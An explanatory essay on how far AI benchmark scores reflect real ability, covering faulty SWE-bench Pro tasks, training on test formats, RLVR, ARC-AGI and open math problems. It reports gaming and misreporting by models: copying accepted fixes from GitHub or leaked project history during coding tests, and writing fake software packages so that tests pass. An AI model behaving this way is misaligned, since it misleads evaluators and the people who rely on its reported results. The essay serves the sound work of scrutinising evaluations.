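A model can score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because broken tasks with weak tests are easier to pass than they should be. That score would be impossible if every broken task rejected correct work. The two reviews in OpenAI's audit give different counts of the tasks with weak tests.

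| | Review with AI agents | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Sound tasks and weakly tested tasks together | 76.7% | 75.3% |

A model that solved every sound task and passed every weakly tested one would score about 75% to 77%. To reach the best score, 80.3%, it would also have to pass 26 to 36 tasks whose tests or instructions should have made a correct solution fail. The top model probably passed more of these, since it is unlikely to have solved every sound task. This estimate is rough because many tasks have more than one fault and some "broken" tasks can still be solved. Even so, part of the best score almost certainly came from guesses, memory or looking up answers.

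So a model that scores 80% on this benchmark has not necessarily solved 80% of the tasks correctly, and a model that scores 60% may have failed many tasks only because the tasks were faulty.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a corrected version of the benchmark. The researchers, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the tasks, and repaired or removed 480 of the 731. That is more than twice the number OpenAI called broken, partly because it includes many small repairs to the grading software. Where the instructions left out something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch then had to solve the new version.

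Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, with no internet access beyond the connection to the model itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%, and the open model Kimi K3 scored 97.5%. The tasks with repaired instructions included 18 that every model setup had failed before. After the repair, all the leading systems solved 15 of them, so most of those failures had come from the instructions rather than a lack of skill.

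The repairs also reduce the advantage of memory, since a model no longer has to guess details that the instructions now state, but they do not remove it. Dan and colleagues note that all the original fixes are older than the models they tested, so a model may still have trained on them.

### Looking up the fix during the test

While preparing the new version, the same researchers found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor studied this kind of answer lookup by having an AI agent read the records of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's attempts at all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The agent concluded that in 63% of Opus's successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Opus usually found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on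 the web, and less often found the fix in the project's history, which the test environment had included by mistake.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, which is much less than the 63% figure might suggest. The two numbers measure different things. Retrieved fixes accounted for 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points of the original score, and the other successes for 32.2 points. If Opus had been unable to solve any of the looked-up tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. Assuming that its results on the other tasks stayed the same, it solved

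(73.0 − 32.2)/54.9 = 74%

of the looked-up tasks without the answer. Opus often looked up a fix that it could have produced anyway, as a student with the answer key open might do on an easy question. Dan and colleagues found much the same in their own case. When they blocked GitHub, 237 of the 351 copied solutions, or 68%, still held up.

The 14-point drop is therefore the better estimate of how much lookup raised the score, but it isn't exact. Blocking the internet also removes documentation that programmers normally use, which could make the drop too large. And a sealed environment doesn't stop a model from remembering a fix, so the 73% may include tasks that Opus solved from memory.

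Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and Jain's post recommends private benchmarks like the company's CursorBench. But Composer had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Cursor reported this openly. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis also found that some models had copied fixes from project histories, and removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for that reason. After the change, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, so lookup may have affected the ranking as well as the scores.

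The size of the effect varies with the model, the set-up and the instructions. Cursor found a drop of less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the same model lost 6.9 points, from 57.5% to 50.6%, when the researchers removed the leaked history. GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 points, and several other models barely changed. When the researchers told the open model Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the project's history, it scored 17 points higher than in the clean environment. Cursor found that models looked up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

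The software that connects a model to the project can affect the score as much as lookup does. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reran the benchmark with GitHub blocked and the project's history hidden. GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% with a plain command-line tool and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex, compared with the 54.4% that OpenAI had reported. The change of tool accounts for about 12 of the 16 points between the lowest and highest scores, so attributing the whole gap to lookup would overstate its effect.

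Blocking network access can also lead models to cheat in new ways. Dan and colleagues found that when some models couldn't download a missing software package, they wrote a fake one, which was enough to pass the tests. The researchers caught this by applying only the model's code changes to a fresh copy of the project and rerunning the tests.

### Tasks newer than the model

SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, tests models on software repairs that are newer than the models, as MathArena did with contest problems. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe a system that collects new issues and pull requests from GitHub, sets up each project automatically and checks that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The researchers record each task's date so they can mark any result where the task is older than the model. They run every model five times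 with the same software and instructions.

They also compared models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

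Every model did worse on the new SWE-rebench tasks, but contamination is only one possible reason. Experts had removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-rebench relied on a language model to judge whether the tests were fair, and that model agreed with human reviewers only 67% of the time, so more of the new tasks may have been impossible.

Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 avoids this difficulty, since both attempted the same tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified but no higher on the new tasks. That could mean that DeepSeek's extra training helped mainly with familiar material. But a proportional gain on the new tasks would have been less than 3 points, which chance could hide.

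Later models do much better on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 64.4% on the SWE-rebench leaderboard for 57 tasks from early 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so it could not have trained on those fixes. With only 57 tasks, the standard error is about 6 points, but a model that only recalls old fixes could not plausibly solve most of these tasks by luck. For some tasks, the organisers now tell the models the names of the functions that the tests call, which removes the fault in the Pylint example.

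New issues often come from projects that a model has already trained on, and their fixes soon become public. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), working engineers instead wrote 100 new change requests for 87 open-source projects, along with their own solutions and graders. Pigott kept 76 of the tasks private. For nearly half of the tasks, the engineers also wrote alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions to check that the grader classified them correctly.

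Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, although it had solved 99.1% of the corrected SWE-bench Pro. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so this gap does not measure contamination. The scores show that leading models can complete much difficult work for which no published fix exists. The typical request is only 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines of code.

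### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a fair test checks only part of what programmers want from a patch. In a study by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

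The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 points below their automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

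Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not properly fix the problem. METR says this does not prove that the models were incapable of better work, because each had only one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to a reviewer. The study also covers only 95 of the 500 tasks, and all the models it tested are now old.

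METR's results limit how much of the models' success could have come from copying, though the study was not about memory. Before the adjustment, maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the patches that passed the tests. They should have accepted copies of the gold patches about as often as the human fixes, at 68%. Even if they rejected every other patch, copies could have made up at most half to three-quarters of the passing patches. At least a quarter must have been the models' own work, though a model may still have remembered a detail such as a function name.

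The gap between passing tests and writing good code also appears in newer models. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports two scores for each model on a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI. The first measures whether the code works, and the second also measures how well it is designed. GPT-5.5 leads on the first with 56.8% but falls to 15.9% on the second, while Claude Fable 5 scores 46.5% and 29.1%. The usefulness of the second score depends on whether the benchmark judges design by the same standards as the people who would maintain the code.

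## Separating practice on one type of test from wider ability

A model can do well on problems it has never seen because its developer trained it on thousands of similar ones. Testing it on new contest problems or held-out sets can't reveal this, since the practice helps with those too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025) call this training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, from adding exercises in the test's format to choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it can make one model look better than another when the main difference is how much of this training each received.

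### How developers prepare models for tests

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained R1 on 26,000 exam and competition questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found other examples in the technical reports of models released from late 2023 onwards. Alibaba included instruction data, meaning sample requests with good responses, in Qwen's pretraining. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta used benchmark scores to choose among the mixtures of pretraining data they tried for Gemma and Llama 3, respectively.

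In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers measured how much a developer can gain by choosing training data that resembles benchmark questions. After removing text that overlapped with the test questions, they ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and trained models on the top-ranked ones. Even these documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest practice question, so most were probably not near-duplicates. The models needed about half as much computation to reach the same scores as models trained on a strong standard dataset. They did best on the ten benchmarks but lost some wider ability. When the researchers chose documents to match 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still did at least as well as the standard ones on the original ten.

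A careful search for contamination does not remove this kind of practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training models to work through a computer's command line. The researchers compared each task with 3,251 test problems, including those of Terminal-Bench, which tests the same kind of work. They checked for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning, which is more than most developers report doing. A search like this can find copied or paraphrased test problems, but a training task that uses the same skills on a different problem should pass.

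### o3 and ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI's designers tried to make practice useless by giving every puzzle a different rule. The public training puzzles show the format and teach basic ideas such as objects and counting, so OpenAI was allowed to train the December 2024 version of o3 on 75% of them. Its staff said these puzzles were a tiny fraction of the model's training data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. She proposed testing whether such systems could handle variations on the puzzles, or the same concepts in another setting.

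ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3, which had no direct training on the puzzles, scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it later reached 60.8%, compared with 75.7% for the December version at its cheaper setting. Lack of practice may explain some of that 15-point difference, but the two versions also differed in other ways. By ARC Prize's figures, the December version cost $200 per puzzle and the released one 50 cents. OpenAI also said that they were different models and that it had tuned the released one for use in products.

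A system can do fairly well on ARC-AGI with no wider ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters and no pretraining on text. It can't read a question or write a program, but it scored 45% on the original ARC-AGI. That is between the released o3's scores at its low and medium settings, though the two models may have been tested on different puzzles.

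Chollet and colleagues, who run ARC-AGI, believe that practice is now inflating the scores of leading models too. The test gives each puzzle as rows of numbers, with no mention of colours, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI's own displays use those colours for those numbers, so the model had evidently trained on ARC-AGI material and recognised the format. The researchers argue that the private puzzles are similar enough to the public ones for a model to overfit to the test without seeing any private puzzle. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how many points it added.

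### Giving every model the same practice

Since developers are unlikely to stop training models for particular types of test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test. They compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

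The researchers tried the idea on 56 base models, which are models that have had pretraining but no later fine-tuning. They used GSM8K and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and estimated the advantage of newer models with the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is the model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one pretrained with the same amount of computation.

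They then fine-tuned every model on the same exercises, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. As a check, they gave some of the older models a smaller amount of practice and compared them with copies that had none.

| Comparison | MMLU, in points | GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same lead after equal practice | under 1 | under 1 |
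| Older models' gain from practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same gain after further practice for both groups | under 1 | under 1 |

Practice alone gave the older models about the same advantage as the newer ones had. Another experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised the test questions. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI, newer and older models did about equally well when the testers checked which answer the model gave the highest probability of following the question. When the testers listed the same answers as options A to D, the newer models led by 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice tests.

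Equal practice can also hide real progress. If a newer model learned mathematics from good exercises and an older one then learns it from 600,000 problems, their equal scores don't mean the newer model's original lead was false. Someone who plans to use a model as released should care about the score before the extra practice. The comparison also holds computation constant, so it doesn't count the benefit of making models smaller. After equal practice, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times as large and much more expensive to run.

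### Wang and Heckel's version for reasoning models

Fine-tuning requires suitable practice problems, and AIME has no official training set. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH-500 score differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They therefore developed a method that uses the test questions without their answers.

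First, the researchers train the model on a single problem with a known answer. The model generates 32 attempts at a time, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones. This mainly teaches the model what kind of response the test requires. For MATH-500, they use one of the benchmark's easiest problems, and for AIME, a problem from 2023.

The model then makes 32 attempts at each benchmark question. Training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. Suppose 14 attempts give 103, ten give 121 and the rest are scattered. The 14 attempts earn the reward, even if 121 is right. This works only if the model's most common answer is usually correct, which is why the first stage matters. When the researchers skipped that stage on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses.

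After 300 such training steps, the researchers tested the model on the benchmark, averaging over 32 answers per question. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, almost all of that lead disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned versions. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on R1's worked solutions, kept a consistent lead.

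The results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of it trained with RLVR were similar.

| | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after equal practice | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| RLVR version | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Lead | 49.4 points | 5.8 points | 14.6 points | 2.9 points |

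The base model's score of 0.6% suggests that it was not answering in the required form, and it clearly had more mathematical ability than that. The RLVR version's score fell after extra practice, probably because the published scores came from other groups' set-ups. Differences in set-up may also explain part of the 27-point lead in the Qwen comparison. Changing the prompt alone can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from about 50% to 72%.

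The method may also draw on memorised answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words, so its most common answer to a problem may be one it memorised. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training the model on half of MATH-500 and testing it on the other half, and the scores were nearly equal. But both halves may have been in the model's pretraining data, so this check can't rule out memorisation.

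The study also cut off every answer at 3,072 tokens. Models like DeepSeek-R1-Distill often write much longer solutions to hard problems, so its true lead may be larger. The method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so there is no simple way to take a majority vote. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title might suggest, which is that many of the 2025 recipes for fine-tuning small open models mostly brought out abilities the base model already had.

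### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this is also true of RLVR in general. They test it by giving models many attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the usual estimate of pass@k is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With 5 correct answers in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 42% and pass@50 is 97%. A model that almost always fails a problem can therefore still have a high pass@50.

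*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

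| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by about 15 points on both the practised and the unseen problems, so the practice helped with new problems of the same type. Over the next 300 steps, it rose by another 16 points on the practised problems but only 3 on the unseen ones. By then the model was mostly learning the particular problems it practised on. Meanwhile, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell slightly.

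Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. One trained model solved 19 problems on AIME 2024, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. The trained model's solutions were also fairly likely outputs of the base model. Distillation from R1, by contrast, raised the model's score above the base model's no matter how many attempts each had. This agrees with Wang and Heckel's exception.

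Lucky guesses are a problem for this argument, because 1,024 blind guesses on an AIME problem would include the right answer about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Their reading was not always strict, since one solution they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. But luck can't explain the whole pattern, because base models also caught up on programming problems, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests.

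Later work disputes this conclusion. For *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, though, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, in which problems typically get harder as the model improves, can also take a model beyond what its base model could do. Yue and colleagues had made their claim only about the RLVR methods of the time, and had suggested longer training and better exploration as ways past the limit.

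These results are compatible if short training on familiar problems mostly improves reliability, while longer and more varied training can add something new. Leading developers now train far longer than any of these groups did, and they don't publish pass@k curves for their base models.

Even where RLVR only makes a model more reliable, the improvement is useful. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is little help to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Most people would call a student lucky for solving a problem that rarely, but would say the student knew how to do it if they solved it nine times in ten.

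### How far practice in one subject carries

Another way to separate practice from wider ability is to train a model in one subject and test it in others. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning experiments showed little transfer from logic puzzles and mysteries to related tests, but those tests were poor measures of transfer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more transfer in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 math problems with long worked solutions written by a stronger model. For comparison, they trained it on the same problems with only short solutions, on programming problems, and on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

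| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, short solutions | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Countdown, long solutions | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Programming, long solutions | 60.3% | 66.9% | not given |

Practice in programming raised the AIME score by 46 points, almost as much as the 51 points from practice in mathematics. Even practice on Countdown, which needs only simple arithmetic, raised it by 27. Practice on short solutions to real mathematics problems raised it by only 2. Ren and colleagues think that the model learned general habits from the long solutions, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake.

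Memorisation could account for part of the AIME gain. The same base model can complete the text of 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and any training that makes it reason at length might also help it retrieve memorised text. The higher science score after mathematics practice is harder to explain this way, since there is no particular reason to think the model had memorised the science questions.

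The transfer also depended on how long the model trained and how capable it was. After a single pass through the mathematics data, the model was better at mathematics but had improved little or not at all on some other tests. Most of the wider gains came only with further passes. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after practising Countdown. Less capable models tended to copy the length of the solutions without getting better at reasoning. The training also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

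OpenAI made a larger-scale comparison using programming contests. It entered o1-ioi, a specially trained version of o1, in the 2024 IOI. Under the normal rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points and placed around the middle of the human contestants, even with a hand-written procedure for choosing among its programs. It passed the gold-medal threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. The later o3 passed the threshold with the normal limit and no hand-written procedure. It had learned to check its fast program by comparing the output with that of a slow but simple one, much as human contestants do.

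OpenAI presents this as evidence that general training works better than specialised engineering. It is good evidence that o3 didn't need the hand-written procedure, but o3 also had more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not said how much of that was on contest problems. The comparison therefore can't show that o3 was trained less for this kind of test than o1-ioi. o3's gain on SWE-bench Verified is better evidence of wider ability, though training on software repair may have contributed.

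### Scores that rise together

If models improved only on the tests they had practised for, a good score on one test would tell us little about the next. In fact, Epoch AI has found that models with high scores in one field tend to have high scores in others too. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether unequal practice weakens this pattern. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well each pair of rankings agreed using Kendall's tau:

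τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. After the fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

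That factor might be something like general ability, but it could also mostly reflect model size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times larger than another will usually do better on almost any test. The study doesn't show that one factor would explain so much among leading models, which are closer in size and much more capable. Zhang and colleagues also used mostly multiple-choice tests, so the result may not apply to long proofs or software projects.

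The ARC-AGI series tests whether the leading models' gains carry over to a new format. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format as the original. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, where players must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The scores below, for models tested in October and November 2026, come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

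| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, is 14 points behind GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2 and 97 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. A good score on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles doesn't guarantee any success at ARC-AGI-3's games. The software around a model also greatly affects its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. Some of the low scores might therefore rise with better software.

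The leading models do well at both. Their scores on the games rose from below 1% within months, so they aren't limited to familiar grid puzzles. But we can't tell from the scores how the models improved. Some of the games are public, so developers could have trained on similar ones, as they could with the earlier puzzles.

METR tests models on longer tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A model can't complete a day's work by recognising one familiar problem, because it has to choose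 the steps, notice its mistakes and recover from them. But these tasks have checkable answers, so developers can use RLVR to train models on this kind of work. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, where RLVR is more difficult to use, which suggests that the gains extend somewhat beyond work with checkable answers.

### When practice counts as learning

Practice doesn't invalidate a model's score, just as it doesn't invalidate the score of a student who learned mathematics by working through thousands of contest problems.

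The comparison with students is less helpful for predicting how a model will do on other tasks. Teachers know from experience roughly what a good AIME result implies about a student, because students learn in similar ways and none has time for a million practice problems. A developer may train a model on far more problems in one format than any person could practise, and on almost none in a similar format. The Tiny Recursive Model is an extreme case, as it scores respectably on puzzles but can do nothing else.

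Chollet and colleagues think this difference is fundamental. They argue that today's models reason well only in fields their training covers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. Their claim about humans goes too far, since a brilliant mathematician who has never studied chemistry will also fail a chemistry exam. Their claim about models is hard to test on the leading ones, whose training covers so much that few tasks are clearly outside it. Ren and colleagues found that practice at a number game improved a model's answers to science questions, which is evidence against the strictest version of the claim about models.

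The variety of the practice probably matters more than whether it happened. The Apple experiments also suggest this, since choosing data to suit ten benchmarks somewhat narrowed the models' abilities, while choosing it to suit 39 others did not lower their scores on the original ten. Developers could make their scores much easier to interpret by listing the benchmarks for which they had built practice tasks. Readers could then give more weight to the results on the others.

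## Setting problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Training on similar problems also helps less, because specialists have usually tried the standard methods already. Open problems are therefore the strongest check against memorized answers, provided that nobody has in fact solved them.

### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 looked up

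The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which were still unsolved when he died. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved and which forgotten, so in early 2023 he began listing them, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The list became the website erdosproblems.com.

In October 2025, OpenAI employees posted about GPT-5's work on the list. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sébastien Bubeck first praised GPT-5 Pro's literature search, which had "solved" problem 339 by finding a solution from 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then reported that it had found existing solutions to ten more problems listed as open, and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described the ten finds as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős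 problems".

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which Bloom's site listed as "open" only because he knew of no solution. The Decoder reported that Weil deleted the post, which other OpenAI researchers had repeated. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. This is unfair, because the mistake was Weil's and the first post had openly described a literature search.

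GPT-5 helped Bloom by looking up existing answers, as a coding model does when it searches GitHub for the accepted fix. The searches give no evidence about whether GPT-5 could have solved the ten problems itself.

Seven months later, on 20 May 2026, an internal OpenAI model did solve an Erdős problem, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. On a square grid with spacing 1/5, every point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6n pairs. Finer grids give more pairs, but the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model disproved this by finding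 arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, so the average number of neighbours per point grows like n^δ. The problem is so well known that a published solution is unlikely to have gone unnoticed for decades.

### What an open problem leaves possible

Testers are more likely to overlook a paper that already solves a problem when the problem is obscure and perhaps a dozen people would recognise the solution. They can reduce this risk by having specialists search the literature again after the model has answered, when the specialists know what to look for.

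The model may also have combined known methods in a way that nobody had tried. Doing that is different from memorizing an answer, though it may be less original than "breakthrough" suggests.

Readers need to know how many problems a model was given to judge how often it succeeds. If a model can solve 1% of open problems, a company that sets it 4,000 will get about 40 solutions, and a list of 40 solved problems looks remarkable if nobody mentions the other 3,960. Leaving out the failures doesn't make the solutions any less correct, and luck doesn't produce a long valid proof the way it can produce a three-digit AIME answer.

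### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Not all 372 results are full solutions. The last two rows below follow from proportions given in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

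| | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Posed to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Solved or partly solved | 372 | 9% |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |

The model therefore failed to make publishable progress on more than 90% of the problems. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Success rates on open problems depend heavily on which problems the tester picks, so neither figure is a general measure of the model's ability.

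The successes don't seem to come from making many attempts at each problem. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. They also count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, but most of the results are general proofs, which can't be found that way.

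OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. For the other results, outsiders cannot tell whether the prompt suggested an approach.

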